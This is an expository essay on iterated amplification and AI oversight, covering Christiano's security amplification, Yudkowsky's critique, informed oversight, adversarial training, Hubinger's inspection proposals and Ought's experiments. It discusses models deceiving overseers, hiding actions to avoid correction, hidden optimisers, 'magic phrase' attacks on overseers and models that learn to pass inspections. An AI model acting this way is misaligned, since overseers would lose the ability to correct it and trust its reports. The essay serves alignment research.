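The argument also requires the simplest questions to be safe. Christiano proposed testing this by brute force on a careful overseer, such as an AI researcher who knows every danger anyone has thought of. One person producing a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He suspected that people who put some effort into finding attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions.

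On that basis, he felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would not contain an attack. He felt fairly unsafe with 10³⁰ and did not know where in between attacks would start to appear. The two figures are about 27 and 100 bits. Without targeted searching, ten people would need 5 × 10²³ years to get through 10³⁰ questions.

These are one person's guesses about a careful human. They don't carry over to a learned model, which may fail on questions that would never trouble a person. A developer who replaced the overseer with a model would have to repeat the search.

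### A step as a table

William Saunders, who had also commented on Langlois's argument, explained what these numbers mean for whoever answers the questions. He distinguished two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has 15 minutes to a day for a task and can read as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a small finite set, and the same limit applies to the answers to subquestions. Anything larger stays behind pointers, which the overseer can pass on without seeing the contents.

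Saunders had at first pictured high-bandwidth overseers when he read about iterated amplification. He came to think that Christiano's approach was meant for low-bandwidth ones, because an attack that corrupts one high-bandwidth worker can spread through that worker's messages to the rest. To give a sense of scale, he translated Christiano's two figures into familiar units:

| What the overseer may see | Around 10⁸ possibilities | Around 10³⁰ possibilities |
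|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Messages can contain more words if they are limited to typical English, because most strings of words aren't typical English, but an attacker doesn't have to follow that limit. "What is the smallest element of [L1]?" is a harmless seven-word message, but a worker who accepted any seven words would face about 10²⁸ possible inputs.

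If the set of possible inputs is small enough, the overseer could answer all of them in advance, and a table of those answers could replace the overseer. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a task could be done through a huge number of look-ups in a fixed table should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

A developer could tabulate a learned model in the same way, as with the million pairs of numbers in call 4 of the iron example. A model that answers 1,000 questions a second would fill in 10⁸ rows in 28 hours. Its computation would stay opaque, but the table would contain its answer to every possible question at that step, including a bad answer that it gives to only one rare question. The same model would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ years to fill in 10³⁰ rows.

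The table is complete only if the model's answer depends only on the listed input. A model that remembers earlier calls or can read a clock could answer the same input differently later. Randomness is also a problem, and Christiano's defence against the magic phrase relies on it. If the model's answers vary randomly, the developer has to run every row many times and will probably still miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs.

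Someone also has to judge the answers. At 200,000 rows a year, reading 10⁸ rows would take one person 500 years, or 500 people one year. A reader who doesn't know whether iron interferes with tablet B can't tell whether the row about it is right. Testing a random sample takes less work but can miss rare questions: if a question comes up once in 10⁸ draws on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that 10⁸ draws will miss it. A person can usually understand a question with a typing error in it, but the table needs a separate row for each misspelling. Harmless rows could also add up to a harmful program, as in Langlois's example.

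### Skills that need the whole sentence

An overseer who sees only ten words at a time loses any skill that works only on longer passages, such as translation learned from examples. Wei Dai suggested this case to Christiano, who called someone limited in this way an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries.

Dai asked how a group of such overseers could match the best machine translation, even if each overseer was an expert translator. The only way Dai knew of was for each person to act as a "human transistor" and carry out a tiny part of a neural network's arithmetic. They would then make no use of their knowledge of the two languages. Anyone could check the sums in the group's log, but they would understand the translation no better than if they had read the network's own numbers.

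Christiano thought that the group could find a different method, in which it works out what a text means and then expresses that meaning in the other language. Agents would ask what a phrase might mean, whether it is an idiom, and where similar constructions occur in a database. A person can contribute knowledge in small pieces. In his example, someone who is asked for facts that relate humans, age and the ocean might reply that young humans don't know how to swim in it.

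Dai had chosen the 20-word sentence in their exchange for its subtle ambiguity. It was about undisciplined children in a class who "couldn't sit still" for more than a few seconds at a time. Christiano's analysis missed one reading, in which the children tended to be unable to sit still. He wasn't sure the agents could find it without searching a very large database or deliberately trying out similar meanings. Dai had noticed the ambiguity without using either method.

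Vision seems even harder to break into small pieces, since an overseer limited to 10⁸ possible inputs can see only about six pixels. Christiano tested this with a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who was researching debate between AI systems. Two players try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports this by saying that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. If the players end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and that amplification could classify images by following such arguments in reverse.

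Three rounds is not much evidence. The players also see the whole picture, so the honest player knows it is a cat before the argument begins. A group of low-bandwidth overseers would have to work this out from the pixels.

Dai also raised the case of predicting a property of a molecule. A network might learn to do this from examples, while a group that reasons in explicit steps would apparently have to simulate the quantum mechanics, and might have to invent the theory first. Christiano replied that the group only needed to find whatever pattern the network would have used. Sometimes this would take trial and error, and might produce an opaque structure that happens to predict well. He accepted that such a structure would need its own safety argument. Small steps therefore don't keep opaque computation out of a system that has to compete with ordinary networks, because the group may rely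 on a rule that works but that it can't explain.

### Does helpfulness survive?

Christiano worried less about losing particular skills than about universality, meaning whether enough copies of the impoverished overseer could together become arbitrarily capable. The copies could recover lost knowledge by consulting dictionaries, data or human experts. These sources carry risks, since an expert can be mistaken or corrupted, but Christiano hoped to separate those risks from the problem of training the agent.

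If the overseer is universal, its answers to simple questions form a small core that can generate any amount of sophisticated reasoning. Christiano thought that, if amplification works well, this core was equally likely to be an explicit one that researchers understand or a messy one learned from people. An explicit core would make the system much easier to analyse and verify. With a messy core, developers could list all the answers and still not know why they produce good reasoning.

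Dai argued that corrigibility might have the same problem as translation. When people try to be helpful, they build a picture of the person they are helping, use it to interpret the request, and balance the person's wishes against their other values and their need to stay in control. They may have access to much of the knowledge this requires only when they consider the task as a whole. If so, an overseer who learned about the task in small pieces would be too literal. The overseer would also miss ambiguities, because someone with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence has a second meaning.

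Dai didn't think turning to outside experts solved this. A system that learns from experts in large chunks risks corrupting them and then learning from the corrupted experts, while one that learns in small chunks won't get all the information it needs. Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

Dai and Christiano disagreed partly about what "corrigible" meant. Dai imagined asking an AI to make some money and finding that it had secretly hacked into a bank because it didn't know its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable agent would easily avoid. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He was looking for a core that never works against correction and becomes more competent with amplification, including at understanding users and noticing ambiguity.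 The core didn't have to be good at these things from the start.

This makes the goal easier to achieve, since an agent can refrain from deceiving its user without deeply understanding human values. It doesn't protect the user from the agent's honest mistakes in the meantime. Dai thought such an AI would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano disagreed that it would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant.

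Saunders suggested that preparation could make up for some of what the overseer loses, because the limits apply only while the system is running. Before that, people could spend as long as they liked training the overseer, writing a manual of corrigible behaviour, and searching for questions that cause mistakes. Dai doubted that the overseer would then be using much human judgement, because a manual good enough to let someone detect ambiguities from tiny inputs would amount to an algorithm that the person merely executes.

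Saunders made a similar point about the approach as a whole. With low-bandwidth overseers, people have to work out explicitly how to reason and the AI learns that, rather than learning to reason from humans. This made him more nervous about whether the plan would work. In a later discussion, another researcher thought low-bandwidth oversight was unlikely to be competitive, and Dai recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between the two versions. Dai was still concerned in November 2025, when Dai's list *Problems I've tried to legibilize* included both corrigibility and iterated amplification.

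### Weaknesses that training adds

If security amplification works as Christiano hoped, each round reduces the weaknesses that the first model inherited from a human, and after enough rounds the system should be as secure as the learning algorithm allows. The method does not remove weaknesses that training can introduce, and a model may be unable to learn or represent a fully secure way of answering.

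A complete table can't rule these out, because only the lowest level has few enough inputs for one. The next model might read whole sentences, having learned from a group that read single words, and there are about 10³⁰ possible 38-word passages of typical English. Developers can check the group's answers to the sentences used in training, but not how the model will respond to every other sentence. The model could have a magic phrase of its own that would never have affected a person.

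Christiano left these weaknesses as separate problems. He also warned that security amplification can't protect an overseer from the model the overseer is training. That requires informed oversight, which means judging a model's action with access to the information the model had when it chose it. Without informed oversight, the system can't safely distil each group into a faster model, and the computation needed to repeat the process grows exponentially.

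## Yudkowsky's objection and the plan to look inside the model

Breaking work into small steps gave Christiano no way to trust the faster model that learns to replace a group of agents. In May 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a critique of the approach, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Two of its arguments concern hidden computation. The first is that well-meaning agents can together carry out a plan that none of them understands. The second is that the model inside a step might do what its trainers asked and also do something else.

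### Good people running a machine they don't understand

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large group of small agents would look like before training compressed it into one model. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the thought experiment about a man who answers in Chinese by following rules. Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

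If the room understands something that the man inside doesn't, the man's good qualities have no influence on it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the man couldn't even express his own taste when the room orders from a restaurant. An aligned agent, one that tries to do what the people it serves want, can apply its good intentions only to things it understands. A group of aligned agents therefore isn't guaranteed to be aligned without some further assumption, and Yudkowsky didn't know which one Christiano had in mind.

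His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers that determine what it does, and the Hessian is a table of how the slope of the network's error changes as those weights change. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, but the method uses some of that information without writing out the table. People can understand a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use the whole method in an engineering design.

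Yudkowsky considered agents who start the day knowing arithmetic, could learn algebra by the evening, and then stop for good. He didn't see how a long series of them could invent this method unless they were operating a Turing machine that ran a much more intelligent program. They would be like an immortal dog trained to work the machine. They might be kind and free to depart from the rules, but they couldn't tell whether the method was serving a good or bad purpose. In Langlois's example, the hidden program came from an attacker, whereas here the group would need such a program to do its job.

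Christiano replied that he wasn't arguing that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thought misalignment came from specific optimisation pressures inside a system. His plan was to build weak agents that contain no problematic optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat.

The two questions from meta-execution, "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?", illustrate what he wanted to avoid. Answering the first produces an estimate of the user's values, and answering the second starts a search for the behavior that scores highest on that estimate. Suppose the estimate is nearly right but gives no weight to the user's freedom to change her mind. The best of five plans will probably preserve that freedom. But among a billion plans, some will score slightly higher because they prevent her from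 interfering, and the search will pick one of those. Christiano had warned in February 2018 that even a slightly wrong guess about someone's preferences could make a powerful search work against them.

This reply supplies the assumption that Yudkowsky found missing, but doesn't show that it holds. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that the scheme is then "back to square one". Someone would have to say which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and the group would have to become more capable without using them. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can divide up thinking, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which they expected different results. Inventing Hessian-free optimization was unsuitable as a test because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

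They also disagreed about where corrections would come from. The Go program AlphaGo could improve by learning from its own searches because the rules of Go determine who won. Yudkowsky imagined a network that plays somewhat better when it runs for longer but never learns the result of a game. If it were trained to imitate its own longer runs, its own judgement would limit how much it could improve. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. But he believed that people would eventually arrive at good enough answers, even if each had little time.

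### X and only X

Suppose a developer trains an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily score each program by running it on scrambled cubes and counting the moves. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI writes a program that solves the cube but also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. This program would score just as well as one that only solves the cube.

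Yudkowsky called this the X-and-only-X problem. A developer can test whether the program does X, in this case solving the cube. Testing whether the AI optimised the program for X alone is much harder, because the unwanted extra could be anything. A careful team has to solve new problems before it starts training, while a team that cares only about X can start at once. He thought such difficulties could plausibly add two years to a project.

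Yudkowsky remained excited about Christiano's work because perfect imitation would avoid the problem. If a model's outputs exactly matched a trustworthy person's, they would have the same properties as that person's outputs and no others. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. He noted that a program that could beat the Go master Shūsaku would be easier to build than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from Shūsaku's. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A perfect imitator of a person would therefore have to be far more capable than that person, and developers would need to trust it before it had made anything safe.

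Inexact imitation might still be enough, depending on how the copy differs from the original. If the copy behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, Yudkowsky would be fairly sure that it wouldn't hide transmitters in its programs. But if all anyone knew was that people couldn't tell the copy from Christiano, it might do any harmful thing that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible but said his approach didn't depend on it. The approach did need informed oversight, meaning that the overseer could recognise when the model had chosen an action for a harmful side effect. It also needed techniques for worst-case behaviour, so that developers could find the situations in which a model would act badly or show that there are none. The imitations could then make mistakes "all over the place", as long as their lower intelligence compared with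 the original didn't make them misaligned. Christiano said that if someone convinced him that either of these was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

Christiano had once considered a method that didn't require looking inside the model. Developers would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, consult a real person whenever the predictors disagreed, and discard those that predicted badly. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each a day of human thought, or about 38,000 years. Christiano expected to need far fewer samples, but he accepted that running a million models would be too slow to be viable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach unworkable. By 2018 he had become pessimistic about training such a collection, even in a compressed form, and more hopeful about looking inside the model.

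### Judging an action by what the model knew

An overseer may be more intelligent than a model and still lack a fact it needs to judge the model's work. Christiano gave the example of a model that is supposed to produce original art, whose overseer may be an excellent critic but not recognise that a painting is a copy. If the model looked up the original in an external memory, the overseer could check which pictures it had opened, but if the model had memorised the original during training, the knowledge would be somewhere in its weights and there would be no record of the model using it.

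Arbital's *Informed oversight* puts the problem more formally. A weak agent A produces an action y, and a strong agent B, who wants to maximise U(y), gives it the reward B(y). The arrangement works if B(y) is an efficient estimate relative to A, which means that A can't predict which way B's estimate will be wrong:

𝔼ᴬ[U(y) − B(y)] = 0 for every action y.

Suppose B values an original painting at 10 and a copy at 0, but gives a copy 10 because it mistakes the copy for an original. A knows that the painting is a copy, so it can predict the error and exploit it. To prevent this, B has to know whatever A knows about how good the action is, though it doesn't have to judge everything perfectly.

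One participant in a discussion of the problem suggested giving a low score to any action the overseer couldn't understand. But some actions work for reasons that are hard to discover, and a model under this rule could never take them. It is also hard to separate actions people understand from those they don't, because almost every action has consequences that nobody foresees.

The overseer could ask the model to explain itself. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares this to a meticulous boss questioning an employee about a report. Developers would train the model to answer questions about its actions in any amount of detail, thoroughly check a random sample of the answers, and punish it severely for any that seemed subversive. According to the FAQ, this is reliable only to the extent that the answers accurately reflect the model's thinking. Rewarding the model for convincing explanations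 encourages it to produce them whether or not they are accurate.

Even an accurate view of the model's thoughts might miss a different kind of failure. Wei Dai described a model that thinks about an unrelated topic and happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Training then reinforces that line of thought because it earned a high reward. An overseer who searched the model's thoughts for a planned attack would find nothing, because the model never planned one. Another researcher suggested inspecting the whole series of models that training produces, and retraining from the point just before the problem began to develop. This assumes that training changes the model slowly, and Dai wasn't sure that future training methods would do so.

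### Ascription universality

Christiano said that for informed oversight, the overseer needs to understand what facts the model "knows". This doesn't require a complete account of how the network works. He tried to make this sense of knowing precise in *Towards formalizing universality*. Suppose a program outputs 1 for the number 113327 and would have output 0 if the number weren't prime. We could reasonably say that the program knows the number is prime, although it can't put this into words. Christiano called this ascribing a belief to a computation.

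An overseer is ascription universal if, for every computation, its beliefs are better informed than any that someone could reasonably ascribe to that computation. No overseer with fixed resources could do this for every possible computation, so its resources grow with the complexity of the computation it is examining.

Christiano's definition of "better informed" uses three sets of expectations. Let 𝔼¹ be the overseer's, 𝔼² those ascribed to the model, and 𝔼 those of a judge who compares them. The overseer's beliefs dominate the model's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

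𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In the iron example, let X be 1 if iron interferes with tablet B and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the overseer estimates X at 0.2, while the computation inside the model amounts to an estimate of 0.9. A judge who learns both figures should still expect 0.2. If the judge would instead move toward 0.9, the model's estimate seems to reflect information the overseer has missed.

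The condition is hard to meet because training can find rules that work without anyone knowing why. If a network has predicted well for a long time, the judge has reason to trust it, and an overseer that ignored its rules would be less well informed. In Christiano's example, a model has learned that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he lies. An overseer with the training data could check how well the rule explains the data, conclude that it is probably true, and follow the model's deductions from it. A model that simulated the room atom by atom would be much harder to follow, because the overseer would have to work out which arrangements of atoms correspond to Bob lying.

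Whether an overseer counts as universal also depends on the judge. If Alice oversees the model, a judge who knows something she doesn't can't consider her universal. A low-bandwidth overseer has a similar problem because it loses knowledge. Christiano's practical candidates included HCH aided by the training data and interpretability tools, but he found none of them plausible without further ideas. The definition is therefore most useful as a standard for the tools, which must produce descriptions of a network that are readable and leave out no relevant information the network has.

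### Ruling out the worst behaviour

Judging one action well doesn't show what the model will do in a situation it hasn't met. In February 2018, Christiano considered three techniques for preventing what he called malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. He worried less about ordinary incompetence. He wanted a model that would never produce an output a strong overseer would recognise as catastrophic, and he hoped it could avoid even coming close to producing one.

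In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on what it finds. It is hard to know when to stop. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so a year's search would find 24 failures. A million copies of the model would run for a combined million years in their first year of use. If failures appeared in use at the same rate as in the search, that would be long enough to reach the 44th, including 20 that the developer had missed.

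Shlegeris and other researchers later tried the technique in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to filter out text in which someone gets injured, and gave people a tool to help them find examples that it missed. They could make the classifier very conservative, which is the sort of safety margin Christiano wanted. But people can recognise an injury when they read about one, whereas a malign output may look harmless. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, describes how superhuman game-playing systems had turned out to be highly vulnerable to attack. Worst-case robustness may therefore continue to lag behind average performance as models become more capable.

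The goal of verification is to prove that no harmful input exists. The complete table from security amplification is one such proof, but it needs a row for every input. A single argument can cover every input at once. For example, if a formula sets a drug dose at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, it can't recommend more than 100 milligrams for anyone who weighs under 200 kilograms. Networks are much more complicated than this formula, and nobody can write down exactly what counts as a catastrophe. Christiano suggested using a slow but reliable model of the overseer as the definition and checking the fast model against it. The slow model would have to be trustworthy too, so he hoped to establish trust at the first round of amplification, where the range of questions might be small, and carry it forward from there.

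Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After a few generations, every human they test solves the problems faithfully. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might find that some were working only because they expected to die otherwise, and would escape at the first opportunity.

Christiano thought tools were more likely to find malign failures than to find ordinary mistakes. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network in small steps that reduce its errors on the training examples, so a part that did nothing on those examples would have had no opportunity to become intelligent. A malign failure therefore has to use parts that were active during training, and developers can look for them by studying the model on its training data. He cautioned that this argument was extremely subtle.

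Using the tools creates another risk, because developers who train away every problem they can see may be left with those they can't. Christiano thought that a team with any doubts about its methods should treat one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. A commenter doubted that transparency could offer a guarantee, since nobody could be sure that the tools revealed every type of failure in a form that people would understand.

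### What the one trained demonstration measured

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether amplification could train a network at all. The network's five tasks were to track shuffled items, find shortest paths, work out the values of variables defined in terms of one another, add up a function's values over inputs that match a pattern, and find the label attached to a group of connected points. The researchers compared this network with one trained directly on the correct answers.

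Amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that showed how to divide up each task, while the comparison network needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that a network can learn to answer hard questions from someone who knows only how to split them, at least when the splitting follows simple rules. The researchers noted that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

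They measured success by accuracy on questions that the network hadn't seen in training. A third of these questions were at the largest size. They didn't examine how the network computed its answers. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to shuffle 64 items, so a network that answered wrongly for a few particular shuffles would almost certainly have received the same score. In Yudkowsky's terms, the test measures X and wasn't designed to detect anything else. This hardly matters for toy tasks, but the result can't show that the networks would be trustworthy on tasks where an unintended aim could do harm.

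### Adding inspections to amplification

By 2020, some proposals included inspecting the model as a separate part of the design. Hubinger (2020) compared several that combine amplification with transparency tools in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In his notation, a model M learns to imitate Amp(M), a person working with M's help. Whenever the developers update the version of Amp(M) that M is imitating, Amp(M) inspects M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using transparency tools and deliberate attacks.

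This ensures that the overseer is at least as strong as anything M has learned to imitate. M could still become stronger than that, because it has to compress the group's work to be worth using. Even a weaker model might hide its deception if hiding is easier than detection. Hubinger therefore thought inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it began, before the model started to obscure it.

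Hubinger proposed checking for myopia, a simpler property that might be easier to check for than deception itself. A myopic model chooses its output according to a fixed standard, such as how closely the output matches what HCH would say, rather than according to the output's consequences. If inspectors could confirm that a model was myopic, they could rule out deception without recognising every form of it.

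Another proposal trains M on the inspection results themselves. M learns both to imitate Amp(M) and to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to it. Hubinger favoured building checks into training because he expected that a deceptive model could fool tools used only afterwards. This raises Christiano's concern that training on what the tools reveal may leave behind the failures they can't reveal. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* concedes that making acceptable behaviour part of the training goal gives only a weak guarantee, which covers average behaviour and holds only while inputs resemble those in training. A model that does some planning of its own might also learn a different objective from the one its developers trained it on.

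An overseer who inspects the model only at the end of training may miss deception, but training on every inspection may teach the model merely to pass. Better inspection tools would reduce both risks. Hubinger repeatedly says the outcome depends on the overseer's tools, and warns that training may not produce models transparent enough to pass the check.

### Whether the first model is already too capable

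Christiano hoped to avoid having to inspect a model much more intelligent than its overseer. In a 2017 discussion with Yudkowsky, he argued that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Each model would then help oversee a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

Buck Shlegeris, who later worked with Christiano on the 2018 experiments, guessed at Yudkowsky's answer. The learning process that produces the first aligned model may have to be powerful, even if the model itself isn't very intelligent. Such a process could create an optimiser with its own aims inside the model, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things. The overseer would then have to find a hidden aim in the first round, without a trustworthy earlier model to help.

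Christiano answered that the first model would be less capable than a human and similar to existing AI systems. He argued that anyone who objected should therefore be willing to say what those systems couldn't do, or why people couldn't align them. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go through a series of increasingly strong players, each trained to imitate a better one.

Shlegeris, still speaking for Yudkowsky, replied that existing networks wouldn't be much help without features such as memory and planning, and that adding them would bring in the hidden optimisers. Christiano thought existing models could probably learn to break down questions, and he was right, since language models can now do this. But this ability doesn't show that the models have no unintended aims, and Christiano too listed hidden optimisers among his worst concerns.

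Yudkowsky later raised a more general doubt about inspecting steps. A person who could reason aloud about Go but couldn't learn from playing it would lack an important part of intelligence. A written stream of thought leaves out this kind of learning, so an inspector would also have to judge a step such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing". Yudkowsky thought that if people knew which properties to look for in each step to ensure that the whole was both intelligent and aligned, they would already know how to build an aligned AI directly.

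Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky believed that dividing up the work would by itself make the model inside a step trustworthy. Christiano's agreement on this matters particularly because he designed the scheme. His plan relied on informed oversight and worst-case techniques that didn't yet exist. He argued that other approaches to alignment would face many of the same problems. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could solve those problems through Christiano's approach without already having an aligned superintelligence.

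They also differed over how much work each new generation of models would require. Christiano hoped that alignment might resemble a good cryptography library, which takes a lot of effort to get right but can then be kept secure against faster computers by increasing its settings. He put the chance that alignment would scale this well at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky put it below one in ten.

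## Ought's experiments with people in place of models

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking, and neither had evidence that could settle it. Ought set out to collect some by having people do the steps. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that Ought used people because machine learning couldn't yet handle open-ended reasoning. Ought had trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to break up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools is the newest, search Google for the parts and combine the results. The system got about 30 per cent of the questions right. With people instead, Ought could at least find out whether a group can solve a hard problem when each member sees only a small piece of it.

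In 2018 Ought built two programs for such experiments. Mosaic was a web app for creating trees of questions and answers with pointers. This closely resembled a test Christiano had proposed, in which people would carry out meta-execution. Patchwork was a command-line prototype for working out how to share a tree among many users and automate parts of it.

Patchwork's successor, Affable, showed how soon such a tree can run without a person. The software stored what people did and reused it when the same situation came up again. Its developer, Derek Elkins, answered questions about how to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. According to Ought (2018), the software could then evaluate every other expression by itself, including ones that loop forever. Langlois had suspected that a group passing pointers could run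 any program without understanding it, and Affable could run any program after a handful of human answers. But Elkins could print the stored actions as ordinary code and check them, which nobody can do with a learned model.

### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought ran a relay that Buck Shlegeris had suggested. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a code editor and a shared document for notes, then passed both to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The relay ended when a player got the right answer, which the website could confirm.

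Ought reported that 98 people signed up and took 281 turns on 40 problems, for about 47 hours of work. A later count gives 103 players and 48 hours. The players solved four problems.

Players solved four of the 40 problems, but the average problem got only seven turns, or 70 minutes. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone, so losing even a modest amount of time to handovers would leave many problems unfinished. Skill also varied a lot, and some players couldn't have solved these problems with unlimited time. Nobody timed the same people working alone, so we can't tell from the relay how much of the failure came from splitting the work.

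Players solved one problem, called Prize Strings, in three turns, each building on the last. After 13 turns on another problem, their answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. The 41 players in the longest chain worked for almost seven hours in total and made good progress, but one line of their program handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Anyone who opened the code could read that line, but to see the mistake they had to understand a large program in ten minutes.

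One player later compared the relay to putting a project down and coming back to it after forgetting the details. Some problems came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but no next step, and reading it could take the whole turn. The player got furthest when someone had left a task that made sense on its own. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that without understanding the rest.

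Mosaic forced participants to split up the questions, which the relay had left up to its players. In late 2018, seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. They finished only a few questions, because one that takes a single person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably, and found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It described the experiments as exploratory and didn't intend them as substantial evidence for or against the idea.

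Time limits made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limits on how much they could read and write, such as 400 characters. That is about 70 English words, which allows far too many possible inputs for anyone to list in a table.

### An honest expert and a malicious one

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers piece by piece to having them judge answers that way. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and if an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, people don't need to rebuild them from small parts.

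The new experiments also resembled the problem of hidden computation more closely. Two experts read a music review from the website Pitchfork, and each answered a question about it. One was honest and the other tried to pass off a wrong answer. A judge who could read no more than 650 characters had to pick the honest one. The judge could ask up to six further questions, and for each one another judge chose between the experts' answers in the same way. Neither expert could misquote the review, so the judges always had some facts to rely on.

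The judge could read what the malicious expert wrote but couldn't see the intention behind it. An overseer faces the same problem with a learned model that has an unintended aim. Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, wrote in 2019 that his best guess about how to align AI could literally involve training AI systems to replace the people in these experiments.

Most of what Ought learned was about practical obstacles. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the tactics they found worked only in this particular game. People also made avoidable mistakes, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several of them and taking a vote. In October 2019 Ought acknowledged it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably.

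### Judging one step of an argument

In the experiment it reported in January 2020, Ought used much smaller trees and wrote the arguments in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that the expert was at least 90 per cent sure was true or at least 90 per cent sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if they thought it was false. A second expert added quotations from the review to undermine the argument.

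Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, quotations supported several subclaims, which supported the main claim. These trees had 4.2 steps on average. Each participant saw one step at a time, without the review or the rest of the tree. They estimated the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the claim was true, given the quotations or assuming that the subclaims were true, and wrote a short explanation.

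At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile. For example, if four people answered 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 per cent. A step counted as valid if the combined figure was above a chosen threshold, and the claim counted as true only if every step was valid.

This rule suits Ought's priority of avoiding accepting false claims, but it can also reject many true ones. If judges accept a valid step 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes on different steps are independent, a true claim with four steps would pass only 66 per cent of the time.

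Ought built 51 trees and collected 2,722 judgements. Of these trees, 49 had enough judgements on every step, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The table gives the results with the percentile and threshold that worked best at each depth. The totals for depths 0 and 1 include all 51 trees.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
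| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

At depth 0, participants were guessing. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right. The 55 per cent in the table therefore shows how much these figures overstate accuracy. Calling every claim false would score 51 per cent, and Ought gained the rest by choosing the settings after seeing the data.

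Results were better at depths 1 and 2 than at depth 0 across a range of settings, which is better evidence that the arguments helped. It isn't clear that a second level of argument added anything. The difference between 65 and 69 per cent is about two trees, and some judges at depth 2 had more text to read than those at depth 1.

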